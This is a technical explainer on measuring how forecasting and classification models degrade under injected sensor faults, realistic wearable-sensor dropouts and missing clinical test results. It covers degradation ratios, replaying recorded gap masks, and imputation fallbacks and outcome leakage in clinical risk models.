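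For each window and fault, the benchmark draws a severity s uniformly between 0 and 1. The strength of the fault increases linearly with s. The number of affected channels also increases linearly for every fault except MissingData, from one to half of the continuous channels (rounded up). The Beijing data have 11 continuous channels, so Noise adds scatter of half a unit to three of them at s = 0.5 and one unit to six of them at s = 1.

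The evaluator draws 10,000 test windows and computes each model's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. This happens once with clean inputs and once for each fault, always on the same windows and with the same true values. For each fault,

Degradation ratio = mean squared error under the fault / clean mean squared error.

The worst-scenario score is the largest of the eight ratios. Each ratio is an average over severities, so the score identifies the fault that does the most harm on average, not the severity that does the most harm. Windmann and colleagues report it with the clean error and the error under the worst fault.

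### When the best clean model is not the best

The next table shows selected models from each task, with all errors as mean squared errors. Errors from different tasks are not comparable.

| Task | Model | Clean error | Error under its worst fault | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.18 |
| | GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06 |
| Freeway traffic | PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68 |
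| | ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27 |
| | DLinear | 0.684 | 0.806 | 1.18 |
| Transformer | PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.566 | 1.31 |
| | DLinear | 0.438 | 0.548 | 1.25 |
| | GRU | 0.664 | 0.707 | 1.06 |
| Air pollution | GRU | 0.281 | 0.352 | 1.25 |
| | TSMixer | 0.359 | 0.414 | 1.15 |

In three of the four tasks, the model with the lowest clean error did not have the lowest error under its worst fault. On the freeway data, PatchTST was clearly the best with clean inputs, but ModernTCN was slightly better with missing data, the worst fault for both. On the transformer data, a different model led on each of the three measures.

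The air pollution task gives a real example of models A and B. TSMixer has the lower ratio, but GRU makes smaller errors both without faults and under the worst fault, so TSMixer's apparent robustness is no reason to prefer it. In a more extreme example from the freeway task, a simple method that repeats the previous day's values had a ratio of only 1.21, but its error under its worst fault was 1.537, about twice that of PatchTST.

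Versions of the same model can also have similar clean scores but differ in how well they handle input errors. Windmann and colleagues compared 14 versions of PatchTST for the air pollution task, all within 3% of the best clean result on the validation data. Four had an average ratio of 2.39 and the other ten an average of 1.33, although the two groups did almost equally well on clean test data. The four were especially sensitive to spikes. They included the version with the best clean validation result, whose error under spikes was 3.46 times its clean error.

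Some techniques that improve forecasts from clean data make faults more harmful. One of them, RevIN, rescales each window using its average and spread, then reverses the scaling on the forecast. On the freeway data, it reduced the error on clean data by 0.063 on average but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071. This is probably because a constant sensor error changes the window's average, and reversing the scaling then adds that error to the forecast.

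Windmann and colleagues also trained models on faults. Like Hendrycks and Dietterich, they used different faults for training and testing. The seven training types were related to the test faults and included a gradually growing offset. This training consistently lowered the worst-scenario ratio on the freeway data, but on the two tasks with a single target it raised the ratio in some training runs and lowered it in others. Training on faults may teach a model to cope with particular faults more than with faulty inputs in general.

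### From forecasts to categories

To apply this procedure to a classifier, an evaluator can keep the faults, severities and paired test windows, and replace the mean squared error with the error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong. The degradation ratio is then the error rate under the fault divided by the error rate before it.

For a classifier, the ratio has an upper limit because an error rate, unlike a squared error, cannot exceed 100%. The highest possible ratio is 50 for a classifier with a clean error rate of 2%, and 10 for one with a clean error rate of 10%. The ratio is also unstable when clean errors are rare. If a classifier makes two errors in 1,000 clean windows, one more clean error would reduce its ratio by a third, and with no clean errors the ratio is undefined. For most classifiers, it is better to give the success rates before and after injection first and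 treat the ratio as extra information.

A small offset changes almost every forecast a little, but it changes a classifier's output only when it pushes a case over the boundary between categories. Nearly all outputs may stay the same until the offset is large enough to push many cases over at once, so testing several severities is especially important for classifiers. The faults that most harm forecasts may also not be the ones that most harm classification. RevIN's probable weakness, for instance, comes from putting the wrong level back into a forecast, and a classifier doesn't output a level. Rescaling each window might even protect a classifier against constant offsets.

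In *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021) tested seven classification methods on 20 public datasets, each with readings from a single sensor. They trained each method five times on each dataset, 700 models in all, and kept the best of each five. They then corrupted only the test data, with two faults that can occur when a factory network sends messages without checking their order or arrival.

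The dropping fault removes a chosen percentage of readings at random and fills each gap with an estimate, because the receiving software would detect a missing value. The swapping fault exchanges readings with others a few places earlier. Its percentage sets the number of exchanges, each of which moves two readings, so a 10% setting makes ten exchanges in a series of 100 readings and misplaces up to 20 of them. The published pseudocode, if run literally, would copy one reading over the other instead of exchanging them, so anyone reusing it should check a few corrupted series first.

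The seven methods differed greatly in how well they withstood the two faults. Benedick and colleagues tried to predict the losses with decision trees, which would have avoided testing every combination, but found this was not straightforward. Their literature search suggests that such tests were uncommon at the time. Of 1,417 papers on classifying time series, they found only 14 that dealt with damaged data in a relevant way, and only three of those injected the damage artificially and then tested models on it. Such tests began earlier in computer vision, where Hendrycks and Dietterich cite corrupted test sets for traffic sign recognition from 2017.

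### Average severity or worst case

A single robustness score usually averages over severities, so its designers must decide how much weight to give each one. ImageNet-C weights its five severity levels equally, and SensorFault-Bench draws severities evenly from 0 to 1. Neither weighting is an estimate of how often mild and severe faults occur in use.

How often each fault severity is drawn can change which model looks best. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, lowering the average severity from 1/2 to 1/3, PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on the freeway data. PatchTST's error under its worst fault was then 0.624, and ModernTCN's was 0.666. PatchTST suits a system with mostly short gaps, while ModernTCN may suit one with long gaps. If evaluators publish the result at each severity, readers can weight the results to fit their own equipment.

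The result depends on how the severity scale is defined. Windmann and colleagues repeated the air pollution test with a fixed share of the eligible channels affected at every severity above zero, instead of a number that grew with severity. The worst-scenario ratio rose by 0.15 on average when half the channels were affected and fell by 0.10 when a quarter were. Higher severity also does not always do more harm. In Becker and colleagues' test of the person detector, two of the 17 kinds of damage did not move its behaviour steadily further from normal as severity increased.

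After averaging over severities, the evaluator still has to combine the scores for different faults. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, although ImageNet-C weights all 15 equally. Windmann and colleagues prefer to score a model by its worst fault, because an average can hide a severe failure and they don't know how common each fault is. On the freeway data, PatchTST has the lowest error averaged over all eight faults (0.587, compared with 0.639 for ModernTCN), but ModernTCN has the lowest worst-fault error.

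Windmann and colleagues' claim that a maximum needs no weights is only partly true, because the strength of each fault at full severity has a similar effect to a weight. If the largest spike were 3 units instead of 7.5, spikes would less often be the worst fault. The worst case also covers only the faults on the list, and adding a ninth could raise the score but never lower it. A low worst-scenario score therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. When the score is high, an engineer can investigate the model's weakness to the specific fault that produced it.

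The worst fault may also differ between models. On the wind turbine data, it was Noise for ModernTCN and Drift for GRU, so their errors of 0.397 and 0.368 were measured under different faults. Comparing these errors is reasonable if a buyer doesn't know which fault to expect. A buyer who knows the turbine's sensors tend to drift should compare both models under Drift alone, at the strengths found in maintenance records.

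## What makes a simulated sensor dropout realistic?

Evaluators who inject dropouts usually state how much data is missing, but the same share can come from different failures. In the Opportunity dataset, which has 19 sensor nodes, a 30% loss could mean that three in ten readings are missing across all the sensors, or that about six nodes send nothing. A simulation measures the classifier's success rate under realistic dropouts only if its gaps resemble those that occur in use, and this depends on several properties besides the share of missing data.

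### Kinds of loss and the availability mask

Fan and colleagues simulate five kinds of data loss that follow the structure of wearable hardware. The table applies them to an invented system with two nodes. Each node has a three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope, so the system has 12 channels. A window holds 10 readings per channel, or 120 values.

| Loss | What disappears | Possible cause | Values lost, of 120 |
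|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Isolated readings | Occasional transmission errors | Any number |
| Time block | Consecutive readings from a channel, a sensor or a whole node | Brief radio interruption | 30, if one node loses five readings per channel |
| Axis | One measuring direction of one sensor | Fault in a single channel | 10 |
| Modality | One kind of measurement at one body position | Broken gyroscope | 30 |
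| Node | Everything from one body position | Flat battery | 60 |

The radio interruption and the broken gyroscope each remove a quarter of the values, but the interruption leaves half of the node's rotation readings, while the broken gyroscope leaves none.

The availability mask can record all of these patterns. Its entry M[t, c] is 1 if the reading from channel c at time t exists and 0 if it doesn't. To delete data, the evaluator multiplies each reading by its entry in the mask. To combine two failures, the evaluator multiplies their masks entry by entry, so a reading remains only if neither failure removes it. The evaluator needs to decide separately whether to give the classifier the mask as an extra input, because a real device can't always detect which of its readings are missing.

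### The same share, different damage

Fan and colleagues tested each kind of loss on Opportunity with 30% of the data missing. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, and "mixed" means several kinds of loss at once.

| Model | Clean | Point | Time block | Axis | Modality | Node | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 80.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepConvLSTM | 83.6 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
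| Transformer | 85.5 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 81.6 |
| GRU-D | 90.0 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| BRITS | 90.2 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| HARMamba | 91.0 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| MCSTN | 93.7 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 91.7 |

The Transformer lost about five times as much from axis failures as from scattered gaps. The sensors take 30 readings a second and a window lasts one second, so an isolated missing reading usually has neighbours a thirtieth of a second away, while a dead axis has no readings anywhere in the window. Axis failures also affect more of the body than node failures do, because the failed channels (30% of 113, or about 34) can belong to most of the 19 nodes, whereas node failures leave the remaining nodes intact.

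The most harmful kind of loss depends on the model. Axis failures do the most harm to the three weakest models, and node failures to GRU-D, BRITS and HARMamba. The kind of loss can also change which of two models is better. HARMamba is slightly better than BRITS with scattered gaps, but BRITS is 2.1 points better when whole modalities are missing. A buyer whose gyroscopes tend to break would therefore choose a different model from one whose radio link drops occasional readings.

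The effects of different kinds of data loss differ more as more data go missing. As the missing share rose from 10% to 50%, DeepConvLSTM and SAITS dropped roughly 11.5 to 14 points under axis, modality and node failures, while scattered gaps and missing time blocks had a fairly small effect on most models.

Damage also depends on what other sensors the wearer has. Fan and colleagues used another dataset, WISDM, which comes from a single pocket-worn device with three channels. A node failure there would leave nothing to classify, so they tested only the first three kinds of loss. HARMamba's macro-F1 fell from 97.8% to 95.0% on average and to 89.8% in the worst condition. On PAMAP2, which has three nodes, the average drops were mostly below one point, and HARMamba's score rose slightly.

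All of these models were trained on the same five kinds of loss used in the test. This training raised every model's average score under failures on Opportunity, by 0.95 points for BRITS and 4.64 for DeepConvLSTM. The table therefore shows how well the models perform under failures their developers expected. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test drift, clipping (readings cut off at the sensor's limit), calibration errors or misaligned clocks.

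### Other comparisons of scattered and structured loss

Two other studies support the main finding with different data. The first, *PulseImpute* (Xu, Moreno and colleagues, 2022), removed between 10% and 50% of each ten-second heart recording in one of two ways. "Transient loss" deletes scattered 50-millisecond blocks, as when radio packets are lost, and "extended loss" deletes one continuous stretch, as when a sensor comes loose. At 30%, transient loss removes about 60 separate blocks, while extended loss removes three seconds, or several heartbeats. The study filled the gaps by various methods and ran frozen classifiers, trained on complete recordings, on the results. Extended loss was harder when the same share was missing, because a filling method can usually reconstruct 50 milliseconds from the surrounding signal but has much less nearby signal to use in the middle of a three-second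 gap.

*FlowPath* (Oh, Lim and Kim, 2025) reports a much larger contrast between deleting random values and removing whole sensors. When Oh and colleagues deleted random values from 18 datasets, their model's average accuracy hardly changed, from 73.1% with nothing removed to 74.3% with 30% removed and 71.8% with 70% removed. They trained the models on data with the same share missing, so these results don't show how one frozen model performs as more data goes missing. On PAMAP2, they removed whole input sensors, chosen at random for each test sample. F1 fell from 95.6% with all sensors to 88.3% with 10% removed, 70.0% with 30% and 54.1% with 50%.

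Fan and colleagues' models lost far less on the same dataset, PAMAP2. No model lost more than 4.4 points, even under the worst single failure tested. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Oh and colleagues deleted 60% of all readings at random before removing any sensors, and they replaced the lost sensors' readings with zeros, which a classifier can mistake for measurements. Fan and colleagues had trained their models on simulated sensor failures. The activities and the division into training and test data also differed, and the two papers don't show how much each difference contributed. The description "PAMAP2 with 30% of sensors missing" is too imprecise to define a test because it omits all of these details.

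### Losing one device, or all but one

A whole wearable device often drops out at once, for example when a smartwatch runs out of battery. Chandankar and Burchard (2025) measured the effect of such a loss in *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation*, their entry to the WEAR challenge, a competition to recognise 18 outdoor exercises from one-second windows of movement data. They trained separate models for each of the four smartwatches that participants wore, one on each wrist and ankle, and averaged the models' probabilities for each exercise. Macro-F1 was 51.7% with all four watches. Losing any one watch lowered it by between 0.55 points (left leg) and 0.88 points (right leg).

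This loss is small because the watches are redundant. All four together were only 0.7 points better than the best single watch, so removing one could do little damage. The result also depends on identifying the failed watch. If a dead watch sent a flat line and its models still contributed to the average, the loss could be larger. Faulty values did more harm in the same competition. When the organisers altered the test windows with noise, rescaling, small rotations and missing channels, a model trained on unaltered data lost almost 4 points.

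*ActivityNarrated* describes a much larger reduction, in which one model was trained on data from sensors at 15 body positions and then received data from only a few of them.

| Sensors available | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 positions | 80.9% | 60.8% |
| Thigh, wrist and head | 70.2% | 48.9% |
| Thigh and wrist | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Wrist | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Thigh | 55.6% | 36.8% |
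| Head | 48.6% | 30.4% |

The model's main task was to describe activities in words. It ranked the correct description first in 29.8% of cases with only the wrist sensor, compared with 36.2% with all sensors. A version trained on the wrist sensor alone did so in 17.2% of cases, so training with many sensors helped even when most were absent later.

These figures show which sensors a person needs to wear, but they do not represent a typical dropout. The missing positions stay missing for the whole test, and the model's instructions list the positions that are present. A real dropout may start in the middle of an activity and end a minute later, without the model being told.

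A sensor's importance also depends on the task. In their Google study *LSM-2*, Xu and colleagues removed all data from one sensor at a time. Without the accelerometer, their model's F1 for recognising 20 activities fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Without the optical heart-rate sensor, its F1 for predicting hypertension fell only from 0.65 to 0.61.

### How often and for how long

To estimate the score in use, an evaluator also needs to know how often each failure happens. Suppose that each of the four watches in the WEAR entry is dead 5% of the time and that no two are dead at once. The average loss is then about 0.05 × (0.61 + 0.83 + 0.55 + 0.88) = 0.14 points. This is approximate because macro-F1 is not a plain average over cases, but a loss of this size would hardly matter to a wearer.

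Gaps are far more common in everyday health monitoring. In *LSM-2*, none of the 1.6 million one-day records was complete. On average, 49% of a record was missing, but the share ranged from 2% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A simulation that removes exactly 49% from every day would match the average but include no nearly complete or nearly empty days. If a classifier works well until about 60% is missing and then fails, such a simulation would not reveal the failures.

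Dropouts vary just as much in duration. In *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data*, the study of one person's smartwatch, blood oxygen readings had 12,928 gaps, of which at least half lasted one minute and nine-tenths lasted three minutes or less. Heart rate readings had only 162 gaps, but their median length was 25 minutes, a tenth lasted more than about two and a half hours, and the longest lasted more than a day.

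A few long gaps can account for most of the missing time. In the smartwatch data, the longest quarter of the gaps made up between 61% and 89% of the missing minutes, depending on the measurement, and 79% for heart rate. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time during the shorter heart-rate gaps and 60% of the time during the longest quarter. Its success rate is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5% when averaged over gaps, but 0.21 × 90 + 0.79 × 60, or about 66%, when averaged over missing minutes. The wearer experiences the second figure while heart rate is missing, so an evaluator who draws gaps from a list with equal probability has to weight the results by duration.

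The stated duration of a dropout also has to correspond to real time. In *Activity and Subject Detection for UCI HAR Dataset*, Saha, Malik and Saha (2025) deleted accelerometer and gyroscope data from smartphone recordings, either in five one-second gaps or in one five-second gap. Before they filled any gaps, accuracy fell from about 94% to 78.2% with the five short gaps and 78.7% with the single long one. They describe each scenario as ten seconds of missing data in total. At 50 readings a second, that is 500 readings, yet 2,500 of the dataset's 10,299 rows (about 24%) contained missing values. A reader therefore can't tell how long an outage on a real phone would have to last to reduce accuracy this much.

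### Which measurements disappear together

Removing measurements at random makes them fail independently, which can make a test much too easy. Heart rate is roughly the inverse of the interval between heartbeats, and in the smartwatch data their rank correlation was −0.99, where −1 would mean that one always falls when the other rises. If an evaluator deletes random heart-rate readings, a program can therefore recover them almost perfectly from the intervals. But in the actual dropouts, the two always disappeared together, as described earlier, so the intervals, the most useful substitute, were never available when heart rate was missing.

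Dependence between missing measurements can run mostly in one direction. Measuring blood oxygen requires a better optical signal than measuring heart rate, so blood oxygen often failed alone. When it was missing, heart rate was missing only about 30% of the time. A simulation that always removes every optical measurement together would remove too much data during the many short failures that affect only blood oxygen.

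Longer gaps also tended to affect more measurements. During the shorter half of heart-rate gaps, an average of 3.8 of the other eight measurements were still available, compared with 2.1 during the longest quarter. An evaluator who samples gap lengths and failed sensors independently would not reproduce this relationship.

### What the wearer is doing

Dropouts may depend on the activity or outcome that the classifier is supposed to recognise. *OpenMHC*, the benchmark for wearable health data, accounts for this with two groups of masks. Structural masks remove random blocks of time or channels, regardless of what the data contain, while semantic masks imitate gaps caused by what the person does, such as sleeping or exercising. If wearers take their watches off to swim, for example, swimming windows will lose data much more often than walking windows, so an evaluator of an activity classifier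 needs semantic masks.

Gaps in the Google data also varied with time of day. They were more common between midnight and 6 a.m., partly because people take their devices off to sleep. Night-time data also seem to be especially useful for some predictions. When Xu and colleagues removed everything recorded between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., F1 for both hypertension and anxiety fell by 5%. Removing a four-hour daytime period reduced it by an average of 0.4% for hypertension and 0.01% for anxiety. The comparison is uneven because the night period was three times as long. Still, spreading the same number of gaps evenly over the day would probably understate the damage to these predictions.

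The outcome may also influence the gaps. For instance, if people with anxiety sleep badly and take their watches off more often, the gaps would differ between the two groups the classifier has to tell apart. Removing data at random would erase that difference. If a classifier has learned to use the difference, a test with random gaps could understate its success rate in use.

### Whether the system can tell

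Some kinds of gap do less damage if the model is told which data are missing. When Fan and colleagues retrained their model without the availability mask, its macro-F1 on Opportunity fell from 90.3% to 86.0% with missing axes and from 91.6% to 83.2% with missing modalities. It fell by only 0.4 points with scattered gaps and 0.1 with whole nodes missing. They suggest that the model can recognise a completely silent node without a mask because the node's silence produces a distinctive pattern. If only the gyroscope has failed, the node's other readings continue, and the zeros in the gyroscope channels are harder to identify as a fault.

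The classifier under test should receive only the information it would have in use. If a reading is stuck, for example, the evaluator's mask has a zero for it to record the fault, but the device would mark the reading as available. Giving the classifier the evaluator's mask would reveal the fault and make the test too easy.

Some devices and data stores don't record gaps. The data in *OpenMHC* come from Apple HealthKit, which doesn't track missing periods. An hour without steps may mean someone sat still or the phone was on a table, and the researchers had to write rules to guess which. A live classifier that reads from the same source would have the same ambiguity in its input.

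### Replaying recorded gaps

Rather than inventing a pattern that meets all these requirements, an evaluator can copy gaps from devices in use and apply them to complete recordings:

1. Collect recordings from the devices in ordinary use, including the days with the most missing data.
2. Mark every reading as available or missing, in all channels at once.
3. Cut the resulting masks to the length of a test recording.
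4. Collect complete recordings from the same kinds of sensor, with ground truth.
5. Draw masks as often as they occur in use, including masks without gaps.
6. Delete the readings that each mask marks as missing, and adjust the system's own record of gaps to what it would be in use.
7. Run the frozen system, with its normal method of handling gaps, and score every output.

The second step requires some knowledge of the device. Garmin's "body battery" score, one of the measurements in the smartwatch study, arrives only every three minutes. On a one-minute grid, two-thirds of its values would look missing even when nothing had failed, so the researchers repeated each value until the next was due.

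*PulseImpute* is an early large example of this approach. The team took 102,201 five-minute masks from a study in which 169 people wore heart sensors in daily life. Of the gaps in these masks, 69% lasted between 3 and 9 seconds, and 2% lasted more than a minute. The team applied the masks to clean electrocardiograms from hospital patients, filled the gaps using ten methods, and ran a program that finds heartbeats. The best method gave an F1 of 64%. Drawing a straight line across the gap gave 1%, because a straight line contains no heartbeats.

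These figures evidently cover only the gaps, not a whole day of monitoring, because filling the gaps with a constant gave a sensitivity of zero even though the detector would have found heartbeats in the rest of each recording. The ground truth came from running the same detector on the intact recordings, so its score before errors is perfect by definition. The test therefore measures how much the gaps change the detector's output, not how often that output is right.

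The smartwatch study adapts the method to data with few complete stretches. It saved every gap in the training data as a template, along with which other measurements were missing at the time. It then inserted the templates into six-hour test windows that could already contain gaps. It placed a template only where enough true values existed for the measurement being hidden and the window's existing gaps roughly matched the template. This preserves the relationship between a gap's length and the measurements that fail with it.

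The study tested short, medium and long gaps on the same windows, regardless of how often each length occurs, so a plain average of the three results would not describe ordinary use. It measured how accurately programs filled the gaps, not how well a classifier performed. But the best filling method changed with the measurement and the gap length, so a test with the wrong gap lengths could favour the wrong method.

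### Why complete recordings may mislead

Replaying gaps recorded in real use does not necessarily reproduce the situations in which they occurred. In *PulseImpute*, the gaps came from people going about their daily lives, while the heartbeats came from hospital patients. The study also discarded recordings that were too noisy for the detector. A gap that occurred while someone was running may therefore cover the heartbeat of a person lying in bed. *PulseImpute* acknowledges that its masks are independent of the signals, and explains that this independence was needed to have true values for the deleted readings.

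Using only complete recordings can bias the result even if both sets of data come from the same people. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, dropouts affected the harder cases, so injecting dropouts into only the complete records overstated the deployed classifier's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. With day-long records like Google's, an evaluator would have no complete recordings to start from.

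Matching can reduce the bias. An evaluator can apply a gap recorded during running only to complete recordings of running, and a gap from three in the morning only to recordings from that hour. The evaluator also needs to weight the complete recordings so that running makes up the same share of the test as it does of ordinary use. Matching works only on conditions the evaluator knows for both recordings. If the gaps occur during unusually violent running but every complete recording shows gentle running, the test will still be too easy.

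### Random removal and recorded failures

Random removal needs no field data, and an evaluator can repeat it at any severity. It suits a first check of whether a system accepts incomplete input, or a realistic test of a link that loses isolated packets at random. For most wearables, it leaves too much information close to each gap to be realistic.

The opposite approach is to wait for real failures and score the system's outputs when they occur. This requires no fault model and preserves every connection between the gaps, the wearer and the activity. Ground truth can still be available during a failure if it comes from another source, such as a video camera. But failures may be rare. If one window in a thousand has a dropout, an evaluator needs about 100,000 labelled windows to collect 100 affected ones, and a single flat battery may account for many of those. The evaluator can also rarely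 tell from a recorded failure what the classifier would have done without the dropout.

Evaluators can still use recorded failures to check a replay test. Suppose a classifier is right in 80% of windows with replayed node failures but in only 65% of windows with recorded ones. If there are enough recorded failures to rule out chance, the replay leaves out some feature of real failures. Perhaps nodes tend to fail during difficult movements, or send bad readings for a few seconds before they go silent. Local copies of readings lost in transmission avoid much of this problem, because the evaluator has both the real gap and the missing data, but a node with a flat battery leaves no such copy.

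## How should fallbacks for missing or suspect inputs enter the score?

When a reading or test result is missing, the software may insert a default value, repeat the last reading, impute the value from other inputs or switch to a smaller model that doesn't need it. It may also flag the missing value through an extra model input called a missingness indicator, return no prediction or refer the case to a person. The score under realistic dropouts therefore measures the model and its fallback together. Clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease or other outcome, are a clear example because many are short formulas.

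### One record, three fallbacks

Suppose that a model estimates the risk of heart disease within ten years from age and one blood test. (The model and the patient are invented.) Let A be the patient's age in decades above 60, and B the test result in standard deviations above the average. The model calculates

L = −3 + 0.5A + B, and risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

A doctor offers treatment if the risk is at least 20%. The patient is 80, so A is 2, and nobody has done the blood test.

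| Fallback | What the software does | L | Risk | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default value | Sets B to the average, 0 | −2.0 | 11.9% | No treatment |
| Regression imputation | Estimates B from age as 0.4A = 0.8 | −1.2 | 23.1% | Treatment |
| Missingness indicator | Sets B to 0 and subtracts 0.7 from L | −2.7 | 6.3% | No treatment |

The default ignores that this marker tends to rise with age. Regression imputation uses that relationship, which the developers estimated from other patients. The indicator lowers the predicted risk because, in the development data, doctors had mostly ordered the test for patients who worried them. Untested patients therefore did better than tested patients of the same age with an average result.

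Regression imputation gives the only correct output if the patient develops heart disease, and the only wrong one otherwise. When the blood test is present, all three systems use the same formula, so testing them on complete records would show no difference between them. The doctor could also order the missing test. If the result were 1.2, the risk would be 31.0%, and the patient would get treatment but need another appointment.

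Multiple imputation draws several plausible values instead of one. Draws of −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8 for this patient would give risks of 10.0%, 23.1% and 45.0%, which average 26.0%. The method is common in research but awkward to use in a clinic. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* that the standard procedure adds each new patient to the development data and imputes again, so the clinic needs secure access to those data.

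Developers can instead fit a separate model for each combination of available inputs, but each input that can be missing doubles the number of models. In the lung surgery records that Tsvetanova and colleagues studied, five of the twelve predictors had missing values, so covering every combination would take 32 models. Only 204 patients died within 90 days, so many of those models would have been fitted to very few deaths.

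A system may also need different fallbacks for different inputs. The *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* treats an unrecorded illness such as diabetes as absent. It uses missing-value indicators for tests that doctors may have had a reason to skip, and multiple imputation for predictors that should always be available in use. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* supplies imputation formulas with a risk model for surgical patients in Utrecht, where staff always know a patient's age and sex when a procedure starts but sometimes lack other predictors.

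### Testing the fallback that people will use

External validation tests a finished model on data not used to develop it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that this test should primarily assess the developers' recommended fallback, if there is one. Most developers don't recommend one, so the evaluator may have to try several plausible fallbacks.

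Simulations by Tsvetanova and colleagues support this advice. Across 600 scenarios, they paired different methods of filling gaps in validation with different methods in use. When clinics were going to fill gaps with averages, validating with any other method gave a biased estimate of performance. The bias depended mainly on the evaluator's method of filling gaps rather than the developers', so an evaluator should copy the clinic's fallback even if the developers used another. The matching method was unbiased by definition, so the informative result is that nearly all the alternatives were biased.

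Developers often validate a model with multiple imputation and then deploy it with averages in place of missing values. Multiple imputation is meant to recover the results that complete data would have given, so the evaluator estimates something close to the score before errors, even though the deployed system will often run on default values. The cardiovascular model QRISK has a similar mismatch. Its developers used multiple imputation to build it for complete records, but the deployed version fills gaps with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that there would ideally be two models, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

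In the lung surgery data, the choice between regression imputation and multiple imputation mattered less, because either could replace the other fairly well. Filling in averages or using only complete records could not replace either method. The registry had already removed variables with more than 20% of values missing, which may have made the methods look more alike than they would elsewhere.

Many evaluators have tested no fallback. *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a 2014 review of 78 studies, found that 42 did not mention missing data and that 50 used, or appeared to use, only complete records. The scores in those 50 studies leave out operational failures, so they don't show doctors how well a model works when a test result is missing.

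### Information that the deployed system will not have

An evaluator usually knows each patient's outcome and can easily give the fallback an unfair advantage by using it. Suppose the evaluator estimates the invented patient's blood test as B = 0.3A + 0.9D, where D is 1 if the patient later developed heart disease and 0 if not. The estimate is 1.5 if the patient became ill and 0.6 if not, which gives risks of 37.8% and 19.8%. With a 20% threshold, the output is correct in both cases. A deployed system couldn't use this formula, because nobody knows D on the day of the prediction.

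Any other information that arrives after the prediction causes the same problem. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts, before an operation, whether a patient will die within 28 days. The model must not use measurements taken during or after the operation. Similarly, a fallback can't use a blood result that arrives the day after the prediction.

Using the outcome is sometimes right, however. During development, multiple imputation has to include it, or the model will usually underestimate the link between the blood test and the disease. Mi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof of this rule and of the opposite rule for regression imputation, which must leave the outcome out. Regression imputation puts every estimate on a fitted line, so including the outcome exaggerates the link. Multiple imputation uses random draws, which restore the natural scatter. Tsvetanova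 and colleagues found that multiple imputation with the outcome also usually works in validation if clinics will use the model only on complete records. But it does not estimate the success rate of a system that has to fill in missing values when deployed.

Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, call these two targets "performance under no missingness" and "performance under missingness". They simulated both and found that the better model for one could be worse for the other. Including the outcome in multiple imputation during development gave more accurate coefficients. But when missing inputs were also imputed in use, the resulting model's predicted risks matched the observed frequencies less well than those of a model developed with the outcome left out of the imputation.

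The outcome can also leak into a score when researchers use it to impute missing values before splitting the data into training and test parts. Researchers with only one dataset often make such splits repeatedly. Wahl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of predictive performance in incomplete data*, simulated datasets with 12.5% to 75% of the values missing and compared imputation before and after the split. Their main metric was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Imputing the whole dataset with the outcome before splitting made the AUC too high in almost all settings, because the imputed test values already reflected the link between predictors and outcome in the training part. The error was worse with small samples, many predictors and many missing values. Imputing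 the two parts separately removed most of the error.

Wahl and colleagues also simulated missing values in use by training models on complete data, then applying them to large new datasets with a growing share of missing values, which they imputed without the outcome. The AUC fell clearly as more values went missing, and it fell most for the models that had performed best on complete data, so imputation did not restore all the lost information. The separate imputation they recommend for research data does not measure this loss, because it still uses the outcome to fill in the test part.

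Mi and colleagues propose a procedure that is closer to clinical use. They draw 500 bootstrap samples (random samples of the patients, with repeats allowed), then fill the gaps in each by regression imputation. The imputation doesn't use the outcome, so a clinic can apply the same kind of formula to a new patient. In simulations based on a study of 3,532 breast cancer patients, this gave less biased estimates than using only complete records, even when just 5% of one predictor was missing. With 750 patients and many gaps in six predictors, there were too few complete records to fit the model in 57.7% of the simulated datasets.

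In their worked example, however, Mi and colleagues fill in missing values using data from all patients before selecting the test patients, so a little information still passes between the training and test sets. They also define bias as the difference from performance on complete data, so some of what they count as bias may be a real loss of performance that missing values would cause in a clinic.

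### When a missing test is informative

A missing test result can itself predict a patient's outcome. A doctor who thinks a patient has a low risk of heart disease may not order a cholesterol test, so patients without a result may be healthier than those with one. This is called informative missingness, and a missingness indicator lets a model use it. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, cites a study in which the timing of many common laboratory tests predicted death within three years better than their results did.

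This help can vanish if doctors change which tests they order, and they may do so because they learn that a test matters to the model. Groenwold calls this "the curse of knowing" and illustrates it with synthetic data. Each of 20,000 simulated patients has one risk factor that a test can measure and an unrecorded one, which could represent a doctor's impression of the patient. High values of either factor make both the test and the outcome more likely. About half of the patients have no test result, and about a third have the outcome.

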